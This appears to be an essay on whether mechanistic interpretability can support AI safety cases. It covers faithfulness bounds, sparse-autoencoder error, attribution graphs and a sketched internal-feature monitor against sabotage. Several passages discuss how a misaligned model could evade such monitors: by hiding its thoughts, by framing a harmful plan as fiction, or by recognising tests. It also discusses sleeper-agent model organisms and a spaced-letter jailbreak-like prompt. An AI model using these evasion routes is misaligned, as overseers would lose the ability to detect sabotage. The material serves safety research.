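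Philosophers of science have debated whether adding detail makes a mechanistic explanation better. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, restate Carl Craver and David Kaplan's 2020 answer that a model must reveal something about the underlying mechanism to explain how a system produces a phenomenon. The model need not describe every detail, and adding more does not automatically make it more explanatory.

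Only relevant details help, and which ones are relevant depends on the question. Craver and Kaplan frame the question as a contrast, asking why P rather than P′. Kohar, in *mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes their standard that a complete mechanism contains "all and only the factors constitutively relevant to P versus P′". These factors are the working parts of the mechanism itself, not earlier causes such as its construction.

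An explanation of the coding assistant's behavior could address why it wrote a hidden flaw rather than secure code, or why it wrote this flaw rather than a different one. The part of the network that determines which kind of flaw it writes matters to the second question but may be irrelevant to the first. A safety case about hidden flaws mostly needs an answer to the first question, so an explanation could omit much of the assistant's knowledge of programming and still be complete for that purpose.

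James Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, explains how an explanation can leave out details, using the example of a pigeon that pecks at red targets. If the target is scarlet, then in a minimal sense its being scarlet caused the peck. But "red" is a better explanation, and more informative despite being less detailed, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

Woodward also introduces the idea of *conditional irrelevance*, which applies when a low-level detail makes no further difference to an outcome once the higher-level facts are fixed. For example, a balloon may burst when heated. The motions of the gas molecules matter to this, but once the temperature, volume and amount of gas are fixed, it makes practically no difference which molecule is moving in which direction. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, adds that conditional irrelevance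 can be partial, with some low-level details still mattering and others not.

An explanation does not improve simply by including more of the network. The weights are a complete low-level description, but they explain very little by themselves. Woodward gives a similar example from physics. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman remarked that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. He knew the underlying laws but not the pattern of dependence that would explain superconductivity.

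A narrower form of the strict view still holds, however. Craver and Kaplan's standard requires *all* the relevant factors. Some philosophers have objected that it is unclear how to determine which factors are relevant to a contrast, and a safety team has to do this. The team can ignore most of the unexplained part of a network if that part is irrelevant to the hazard, but it has to show the irrelevance first.

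### Showing that the remainder is irrelevant to one hazard

Let K be the features that researchers know about and monitor, R the remainder, and H the hazard. Full conditional irrelevance would mean that

P(H | do(K = k, R = r)) = P(H | do(K = k, R = r′))

for every state k of the known features and any two states r and r′ of the remainder that can occur with it on the stated inputs. The "do" means that researchers set these states by intervention instead of waiting for them to occur.

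A safety case needs less than this. The remainder is allowed to affect how well the assistant programs, and it is even allowed to prevent hidden flaws. It only must not produce them while the known features look safe. So it is enough that

P(H | do(K = k, R = r)) ≤ ε

for every k that the monitor treats as safe and every r that can occur with it, where ε is some acceptably small probability.

If this holds, any process that leads to a hidden flaw has to activate a known feature along the way, even if it starts in the remainder. The monitor will detect that activation, so the researchers do not have to know what started the process.

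To support the inequality for the coding assistant, a team would first have to define the hazard and state which requests the claim covers. The definition could, for instance, separate flaws that the model represents as flaws from those it does not. The team could then hold the known features at safe values, swap in the remainder from other requests, and count the hidden flaws that appear.

Swapping can miss dangerous states of the remainder because they may be very rare. If one request in a million puts the remainder into such a state, a thousand swaps from randomly chosen requests have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. Swapping may also create combinations that never occur in real use, so a flaw that appears in the experiment might not be a real danger. The team would need requests designed to provoke the hazard and an argument about the states it did not try. A mathematical bound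 on the remainder's effect would be the best such argument, where one is available.

### The interpretability sketch of a safety case

The most developed attempt to build a safety case on a bottleneck of this kind dates from November 2024, when Grosse published the drafts summarised in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could contribute to a catastrophe through misuse or by acting autonomously. Anthropic had already suggested in that policy that assurance at this level might require using interpretability to show that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. Grosse presented the drafts as hypothetical examples because it was "not yet obvious" how to rule out threats from AIs with sophisticated strategic abilities, according to the introduction quoted in *Three Sketches*.

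The threat in the interpretability draft is sabotage, which includes undermining the company's oversight of the model. The central claim is that the model cannot carry out sabotage without triggering a monitor on its internal features. Four steps support it:

1. Researchers use sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find features of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. They also look for features of medium concern, which are worrying only in some contexts.
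2. They validate these features on "model organisms", which are models that a red team has deliberately made misaligned. One example is a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until it meets a particular trigger. The red team tries to get such a model to misbehave without detection, and a blue team tries to catch it.
3. The company monitors the features during deployment and examines any session that triggers the monitor.
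4. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model.

The draft also has researchers steer the model's features to check whether it behaves well only when it classifies its situation as a test. It forbids training the model against the features the safety case relies on, since that could suppress them without making the model safer.

A model might conceivably learn to hide its thoughts without such training. The draft assumes that succeeding at the first attempt would require capabilities well beyond what is plausible, but Grosse notes that an actual safety case would have to justify this assumption. One reader suggested testing it by asking Claude to write a guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and checking whether larger models are better at this.

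The withdrawal rule requires very precise features. If a model handles a million sessions a day and a high-concern feature activates by mistake in one out of every 100,000, there will be ten false alarms a day, enough to force a withdrawal within days. The summary of the sketches lists as an acknowledged limitation that features may not cleanly separate harmful contexts from harmless ones, such as writing a thriller.

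### Finding features that almost never activate

Goldowsky-Dill, who pointed out that ordinary use will supply almost no examples of high-concern features, also went through the possible ways around this.

Researchers could look for the features in an earlier version of the model, before safety training, and hope they still work in the final version. They could feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write itself. They could instruct it to behave badly, although a model that is safe to release should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to. Or they could disturb its activations until it misbehaves. All of these methods find the features in artificial conditions and rely on the same features being active when the model misbehaves on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers might gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would find it hard to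 become highly confident.

Features of medium concern are easier, since models lie harmlessly when they role-play a dishonest car salesman or play a party game. A deception feature learned from these cases might also activate when a model assures a programmer that sabotaged code is safe. But *The Secret Agenda* found that most features with deception in their labels stayed inactive while models lied in a game, so researchers would have to test directly whether the feature transfers.

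Someone involved in the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem. A combination of features might work better than any single one. For example, the monitor could respond when the feature for a harmful plan is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms from thrillers, but a model could then evade the monitor by framing its plan as fiction.

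### Why sabotage would have to involve the known features

Suppose researchers find a good feature, and disabling it in a misaligned model organism stops the sabotage. This shows that the feature was necessary for that sabotage in that model. The sketch requires the much stronger claim that the deployed model cannot commit any sabotage without the feature. One critic asked what could justify confidence in this claim, since sabotage might also come from a different combination of features or from a mechanism that does not divide neatly into features. The critic also expected the evidence to weaken as models become more capable and find more ways to cause harm.

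Another reader gave the best defence of the approach, with two conditions. The feature would have to be necessary for every act of sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers would have to find it with very little searching through those same cases. The second condition guards against coincidence. If a million features are each active in a tenth of all transcripts, about a thousand would be active in any three given transcripts by chance. A team that searched for features active in three acts of sabotage would therefore find many meaningless ones.

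If both conditions held, this reader would be at least 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt at sabotage. A feature that misses at most one attempt in five cuts the risk at least fivefold, provided that the company shuts the model down after catching it. The reader doubted that anyone would find such a feature, and worried that the model organisms might coordinate to mislead the evaluation.

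A fivefold reduction in risk is a large benefit, but the sketch claims that the model *cannot* carry out sabotage undetected. The defence replaces that claim with a weaker one about probability. This is probably the right correction, since experiments on model organisms sample only some of the states that the remainder can take.

Another criticism is that the argument hardly needs a mechanistic explanation. A developer could replace the features with any classifier that detects catastrophic behaviour, validate it on the same model organisms and apply the same withdrawal rule. An interpretable feature would still have an advantage if it worked better in untested situations. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoder-based classifiers are evidence against assuming that it would, although they cover only certain classifiers and tasks.

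### From the sketch to actual risk reports

Anthropic has since carried out one part of the sketch on a real model. It steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test whether the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, and found that this was partly true. Natural language autoencoders may also ease the problem of features without examples, since they can describe an activation without anyone first collecting and labelling cases where a particular feature is active. Their descriptions still need to be checked by other means.

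Anthropic has also written safety arguments about deployed models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Working with real deployments exposed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed.

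Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise deals mostly in degrees of likelihood. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four separate arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

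## What a faithfulness score implies about rare behaviour

Risk reports such as Anthropic's describe hazards as unlikely, which is a claim about probability. Faithfulness scores are usually percentages, but not all of them can be read as probabilities. For one kind of score, a 99% faithful explanation that contains nothing dangerous implies that the network is at least 99% safe, though that is not very safe for a widely used system.

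### The basic bound

Suppose an explanation is detailed enough to predict the network's output on any input, and inputs come from a fixed distribution, such as the requests a coding assistant receives in a normal week. Let β be the probability that the explanation predicts a harmful output, and ε the probability that the network's output differs from the prediction.

Whenever the network produces a harmful output, either the explanation predicted harm or it did not. The first case has probability at most β. The second is a disagreement, so it has probability at most ε. Therefore

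P(harmful output) ≤ β + ε

The bound can't be improved without further information. If every prediction of harm is correct, and every disagreement is a harmful output that the explanation predicted would be harmless, the probability of harm is exactly β + ε.

Suppose an explanation of the coding assistant never predicts a hidden security flaw (β = 0) and matches the assistant's output 99% of the time (ε = 1%). If people use the assistant a million times a day, this score is consistent with up to 10,000 flawed answers a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the explanation would have to match 999,999 of every million outputs.

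The true number is probably far lower, since most disagreements will be about things like variable names. A team could count only the disagreements about whether an output is harmful, which would make ε smaller. But someone would then have to judge every output for harm, and hidden flaws are hard to see.

### Scores that do not give ε

The bound requires a rate of disagreement, but many published scores measure something else. For example, "loss recovered", the usual score for sparse autoencoders, is a ratio of average losses.

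In the earlier example, an approximation raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 and recovered 95%. The average rise of 0.4 could come from a rise of 0.4 on every word, with no change in the network's top predictions. It could also come from a rise of 8 on one word in 20 and no change on the rest, which could change up to 5% of the top predictions. Even with 100% recovery, predictions could change on every word if the increases and decreases in loss cancel out.

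*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) shows that the score can make an explanation look more faithful than it is. Its 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting activations to zero, a baseline that severely damages the model. But when the autoencoder's approximations replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

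Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more useful here. It compares the probabilities that the network and the explanation give to every possible output, and it is zero only if they are identical. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average divergence is D, the network's probability of harm differs from the explanation's by at most √(D/2). To guarantee a difference below one percentage point, the average divergence must be below 0.0002. At 2 or above, the inequality gives no information.

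### Where the disagreements fall

If a circuit's disagreements with the network were spread evenly over the network's behaviour, few would involve anything rare, which would be reassuring. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the spread is even for ordinary mistakes. They measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the network, separately for prompts the network gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

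When the task was to finish a sentence with the right name, four circuits for GPT-2 small matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the network's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. One was the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

In a further test on 26,000 new prompts, GPT-2 made 225 errors. Zhang and colleagues compared Wang's circuit with an extended version, to which they had added attention heads at particular positions in the sentence in order to reproduce more errors. If a wrong name stands in for the hazard, their percentages give these values for the bound:

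| | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Network's errors reproduced | 32 | 169 |
| Network's errors missed | 193 | 56 |
| Errors predicted that the network did not make | 170 | 276 |
| β (share of prompts with a predicted error) | 0.78% | 1.71% |
| ε (share of prompts with a disagreement) | 1.40% | 1.28% |
| β + ε | 2.17% | 2.99% |

The true error rate was 0.87%, so both bounds hold. The two circuits have almost the same ε, although one misses 86% of the errors and the other only 25%. A reader who saw only their overall agreement, 98.6% and 98.7%, would think they were equally good. The extended circuit even has the looser bound, because it predicts more errors.

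Disagreements were also far from evenly spread. Errors made up 0.87% of the prompts but 53% of the original circuit's disagreements.

Circuits may match a model's errors less often than its correct answers because errors tend to be made by narrow margins, which any small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. The gap shrank or disappeared on some multiple-choice science questions, but on the name task it remained for every circuit. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap either, because one model got 38% of the science questions used to find its circuit wrong, and a small circuit still matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. However, on a code-documentation task, one circuit matched errors slightly better than correct answers.

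These percentages show that a team can't assume that the cases where its explanation disagrees with the model are mostly harmless. They shouldn't be applied to hidden security flaws, though, because such a flaw is not much like a wrong name.

### Average-case and worst-case evaluation

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had already looked for the inputs on which circuits do worst. They tested three published circuits. One was Wang's, one completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, and one predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. For each circuit they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 other inputs that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence between network and circuit on all million pairs.

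| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

All three means are above 2, so Pinsker's inequality would give no bound on harm even if applied to the averages. The worst cases look ordinary. For example, after "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the network's top answer is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them". But on the year task, the circuit's top answer matched the network's even in the ten worst cases, so a large divergence does not always mean a disagreement that matters.

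This test was harsher than the ones the circuits were built to pass, because the replacement activations could come from sentences with a different place or object. With the original, more closely matched pairs, the averages improved, but the worst case was still about 15 standard deviations above the mean for the name circuit and about 10 for the Python circuit.

Many of the worst sentences for the name circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the network outside the circuit might be dormant in most contexts and become active around romantic objects. Zhang and colleagues later found more direct evidence that the object matters. They took the 137 errors that only their extended circuit reproduced, and replaced the information its added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack". This restored the correct name in 107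 cases, though they could not identify which property of the object was responsible. Wang's explanation gives the object no role, so studying these rare failures uncovered part of a mechanism that the explanation had left out.

The largest divergence in a sample may understate the worst case, because an untested input might diverge more. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) avoids this problem for small image-recognition networks by certifying that a circuit stays close to the network on every input within a set distance of chosen images. Tiny changes to an image broke the circuits that sampling-based methods had found.

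### When the inputs change

The basic bound holds for one distribution of inputs, and use rarely stays the same. Suppose that under the new distribution, no input is more than w times as likely as before. The probability of a disagreement is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree. Each term in that sum grows by at most a factor of w, so

P(harmful output on new inputs) ≤ β′ + wε

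where β′ is the probability that the explanation predicts harm on the new inputs.

Suppose requests about login code rise from 1% to 20% of the coding assistant's work, and the mix of requests within each group stays the same. Then w is 20, and an ε of 1% becomes a disagreement term of up to 20%. At w = 100 the term can reach 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. An attacker can easily push w much higher by repeatedly sending one unusual prompt. If that prompt used to be one request in a billion and is now every request, w is a billion.

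If wholly new inputs appear, no finite w exists, so there is no bound. An explanation that matched the network on every old input could still fail on all the new ones.

Experiments suggest this is a practical problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the numbers that determine where the networks attend. On familiar bracket patterns, a version with only four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. So a simplified model can make a network look less or more reliable on new inputs than it is.

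Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found similar failures when they varied a task only slightly. One of their tasks lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. The formula needs disagreement rates and these scores are averages, so they can't go into it, but a drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is large.

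### What sampling can establish

So far ε has been a known number. In practice a team has to estimate it by running the network on sample inputs and comparing its outputs with the explanation's predictions.

Suppose the team tests n independent inputs and finds no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives ε ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The team can therefore be 95% confident that ε is at most about 3/n. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a more general version for percentiles. In one of their examples, 59 samples are enough to be 95% confident that the largest value seen exceeds the true 95th percentile, which agrees with the 3/n bound because 3/59 is about 5%.

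With 10,000 clean samples, the bound on ε is 0.03%, or 300 uses in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean samples.

For this bound on the probability of harm, an explanation that researchers have checked only by sampling adds nothing to ordinary testing. The team could skip the explanation, run the network on the same n inputs and check the outputs for harm. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that the probability of harm is at most 3/n. The explanation gives a bound of β + 3/n, which is no better and may be worse.

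The 3/n rule assumes that researchers chose the explanation before drawing the samples. If they tried 1,000 explanations on those samples and kept one that matched the model on every sample, the bound rises to about 10/n, unless they test that explanation again on new samples.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out such guarantees for labels that name the concept a neuron responds to. Researchers usually score a list of candidate labels on sample images and keep the best. If the images are independent and the list contains C candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ every label's measured accuracy is within

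√( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. For 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, that is 2.3 percentage points. Narrowing it to a hundredth of a percentage point would take about 530 million images.

Rare concepts cause a second problem. Yan and colleagues simulate a neuron that is active on 5% of images and a concept that is present in 0.1% of them. The concept agrees with the neuron on 95% of images, mostly because both are absent, yet it is present in fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron. This makes accuracy, the rate of agreement, nearly useless here, although it is the quickest score to estimate reliably. Recall, the share of images containing the concept on which the neuron is active, is more informative. But a sample of 10,000 images includes only about ten that contain the concept, so recall can be guaranteed only to within 43 percentage points either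 way.

### When an explanation adds something

An explanation can improve on direct testing when harm is hard to recognise from outputs. Suppose reviewers notice only a tenth of flaws. If they see none in n answers, the upper bound on the flaw rate is 30/n, rather than the 3/n it would be if they noticed every flaw. If nobody knows how often reviewers miss flaws, the test can't bound the flaw rate.

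Comparing the network's output with the explanation's prediction doesn't require this judgement, since a simple program can check whether two texts match. A team that had established β by studying the explanation itself could then bound the harm at β + 3/n without recognising any flaws. But the explanation would have to predict the network's exact output, and explanations of large language models are far from being able to do that. The method is more realistic for a network that only answers yes or no.

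An explanation can also support reasoning about inputs outside the sample. In the largest-number networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the copying step becomes unreliable when all four numbers are very small, as they are in about 0.01% of lists. If a team could establish from the mechanism that the network is right on all other lists, it would only need to test the small-number lists. After 300 tests there without an error, it could be 95% confident that the error rate on those lists is at most 1%, and so at most one in a million overall. Sampling from all lists would take three million tests to reach the same result.

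This example relies mostly on the argument about the other lists. If that argument is a proof, those lists don't need to be sampled. If it is only a plausible account that has matched the network so far, the one-in-a-million figure depends on the account being right.

For the coding assistant, similar reasoning might start from evidence that it writes hidden flaws only when a certain feature is active. Testers could then concentrate on requests that activate the feature, and statistical estimators for events too rare to sample could use the same information. An explanation might also show why the network behaves as it does, and therefore which input changes should make no difference. This would help with new inputs, where sampling gives no bound. However, the bracket-matching results give reason not to trust such an extrapolation without testing it.

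### Explanations that hold for some inputs

If an explanation is right about some inputs and wrong about others, it helps to know which inputs it gets right. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which an explanation passes every interchange intervention. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found this too rigid, because one failed intervention counts as total failure. They developed a more flexible version.

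In one study, researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and proposed several candidate algorithms, such as adding the first two numbers and then the third. Each informative candidate was only partly faithful in the network's middle layers, so they divided the inputs among the candidates. Their procedure finds the candidate that covers the most inputs at a chosen level of faithfulness, assigns those inputs to it, and repeats with the remaining inputs. Any input that no candidate can explain goes to a trivial model that makes no claim about intermediate steps.

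Faithfulness trades off against the share of inputs explained. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, single candidates explained at most about 50% of the inputs at 100% faithfulness, while two combinations explained 75% and 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the required faithfulness to 80%, every candidate covered all the inputs, so an 80% score may give little information about any particular input.

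For a safety claim, let A be the set of inputs that the explanation covers. If it predicts no harm on A and disagrees with the network on a fraction ε_A of those inputs, then

P(harmful output) ≤ P(A) × ε_A + P(not A)

An explanation with 88% coverage and no disagreements cannot rule out rare behaviour in 12% of uses, which is worse than the 1% in the first example. But unlike in that example, the team knows which inputs make up the 12%, so it can have the system refuse them, send them to a person, or test them much more heavily.

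To do this, the team needs a way to tell whether a new input belongs to A. The logic task has only 64 possible inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues could check all of them. For a coding assistant, the team would need a general rule. Rai and colleagues tried to find natural groups by clustering inputs by the network connections that matter most for each. This worked best where the mechanisms differed most clearly. In subtler cases the groups were not consistently better than random ones, and it is still an open question how to assign new inputs to a group.

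Better groups could also help researchers find mechanisms that matter for only a few inputs, which attribution scores averaged over a whole dataset tend to miss.

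## How much current explanations leave unexplained

No full explanation of a large language model exists, so nobody knows how often one would fail to match the model. Researchers have instead measured what particular tools miss, as a share of an activation, of the model's predictions or of its neurons. The unexplained share can be small on one of these measures and large on another.

### The error of a sparse autoencoder

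When a sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into an approximation x̂, the reconstruction error is the vector x − x̂. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect approximation scores 0, and one that is no better than guessing x̄ every time scores 1.

Even when FVU is low, the model can behave differently with the approximation in place. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a small research log, describes a common setting in which, at larger scales, greater variation in the activations inflates the reconstruction score, while the approximation preserves the model's behaviour less well.

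The direction of the error also matters. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee compared autoencoder errors with random changes of the same size. The autoencoder errors damaged the model's predictions more, so Gurnee called them pathological. Two later studies replaced the random changes with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the extra damage disappeared. This is probably because a network ignores most random directions but uses the directions in which its own activations differ. If so, the errors are not especially strange, but they still damage predictions more than random changes of the same size.

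The drop in performance that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-4 was not unusual. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at one layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. To study a circuit, researchers have to insert autoencoders at several layers, which may reduce performance further. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert a rise in loss into computing power, so these figures are rough.

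### What the "dark matter" contains

Olah used "dark matter" for features that nobody has found, but Engels and colleagues use it for the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. To test whether this reconstruction error has any structure, they collected about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, then fitted linear regressions to predict each error from the original activation. If the errors were noise unrelated to the activations, the regressions would fail to predict them on new data.

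On activations held back for testing, they explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error and, depending on the layer and the autoencoder, between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector itself.

The predictable part probably includes features that the autoencoder has not learned, which a linear regression can pick up if they are directions in the activation. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, seems different, because new autoencoders trained on it reconstructed it less accurately and found less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. The journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a category of "introduced error", which comes from the autoencoder and not from the network. But nonlinear error raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so researchers cannot ignore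 it.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error (the part a regression cannot predict) stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew by orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features stayed the same. For example, suppose an autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and a regression can predict half of that. The nonlinear part is then 10% of the variance. If a larger autoencoder leaves 15% unexplained and a regression can predict a third of that, the nonlinear part is still 10%. Allowing more features to be active at once reduces the nonlinear part, but each activation then takes longer to explain.

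An autoencoder's average FVU doesn't show where its errors occur. An average of 10% could mean that the autoencoder misses a tenth of every activation, or nearly everything in one activation out of ten. Engels and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and found that the larger ones mostly struggled in the same contexts as the smaller ones. This finding matters most for safety because a team that doubles the size of its autoencoder may improve its average without learning much about the inputs it understood least.

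### Replacement models and error nodes

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how features at one layer produce features at the next. To do this, they built a *replacement model*, a more interpretable model that stands in for parts of the original. Their model replaces the transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token, and keeps its attention layers, which move information between tokens.

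The replacement part is a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature takes its input from the network's state at one layer and helps imitate the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real MLP outputs with few active features.

The largest replacement model tested for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test deliberately included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but fairly small errors at each layer were enough to change half of these predictions, partly because errors compound from one layer to the next. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, a transcoder with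 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding back the transcoder's error at each point. They also hold the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the researchers produced it by adding the errors back.

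They then draw an *attribution graph*, which has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and edges that show how strongly one node influences another. Each correction becomes an *error node*, which influences later nodes but has no incoming edges because nobody knows what produced it. A researcher tracing an output backwards has to stop at an error node.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. In one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80, meaning about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt, was 0.61. It is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If researchers can account for 80% of the input at each of three steps, they can trace only 51% of the influence through all three.

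People usually read a simplified version of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove 90% of the nodes while losing only 20% of the explained behaviour. The simplified graph suits someone who wants to know the main reason for an answer, but someone looking for a faint sign of something dangerous might want to see the removed nodes.

The scores also do not count everything the graphs leave unexplained. Because the researchers fix the attention patterns, the graphs do not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because a feature was active on the correct option, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". The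 missing step does not appear as an error node, so a graph could have an excellent completeness score and still omit the most interesting part of the computation.

A graph can also describe the wrong mechanism. To test for this, the researchers made the same change inside the original model and the corrected replacement model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

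Explanations can miss much more of a model's computation on unusual prompts than on average. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They were not surprised, because the prompt was unlike typical text, but attackers often write such prompts.

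### A refusal traced to error nodes

In April 2025, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey at Anthropic described a similar failure in more detail. They wrote "bomb" with spaces between the letters and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make one, and it refused. At first the attribution graph looked ordinary, with the letters activating features for bombs, then features for harmful requests, and then producing the refusal.

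But the features for *making* a bomb, which explained refusals of more direct requests, were missing. A feature for bombs in general did feed into the features for harmful requests, but it was even more active when someone asked how to detect a bomb, a question the model was willing to answer. That feature therefore could not fully explain the refusal. When Chen and Lindsey set it aside and traced the features for harmful requests further back, they found mostly error nodes.

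Although the graph was only a partial explanation, it led the researchers to a mistake in the model that they were not looking for. The word "make" had little weight in the graph, so they predicted that the model would refuse even if they replaced "make" with "detect". The model did refuse, and wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. It also refused a plain question about how to detect a "B O M B".

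The researchers never found the cause. They speculated that the spacing resembled jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the model had learned to refuse, but saw no direct evidence of this. The unknown cause determined whether the model answered a harmless question. Here it made the model more cautious, but an unexplained influence could presumably also make a model less cautious.

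### The claim that most neurons are understandable

Researchers turned to autoencoders and transcoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence and that they can study neurons directly.

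The essay's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. The audits examine *neuron poles*, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. About 2–4% are not yet understood.

These percentages depend on which activations researchers count and how they separate concepts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the same era. It has one function if only strong activations count, but several related ones if weak activations count too. Researchers must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept or two. Cammarata says the numbers should be a broad guide, not a precise score. In smaller samples that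 he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

A safety team might care a lot about the weak or rare activations. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Labeling that neuron "Colorado" would be right nearly every time, but if the rare role involved security flaws instead, the label would omit what the safety team needed to know.

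Tigges and colleagues also tested how well written descriptions predict neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom matches the description. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired, but the result covers only strong activations.

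### Why readable neurons do not explain behaviour

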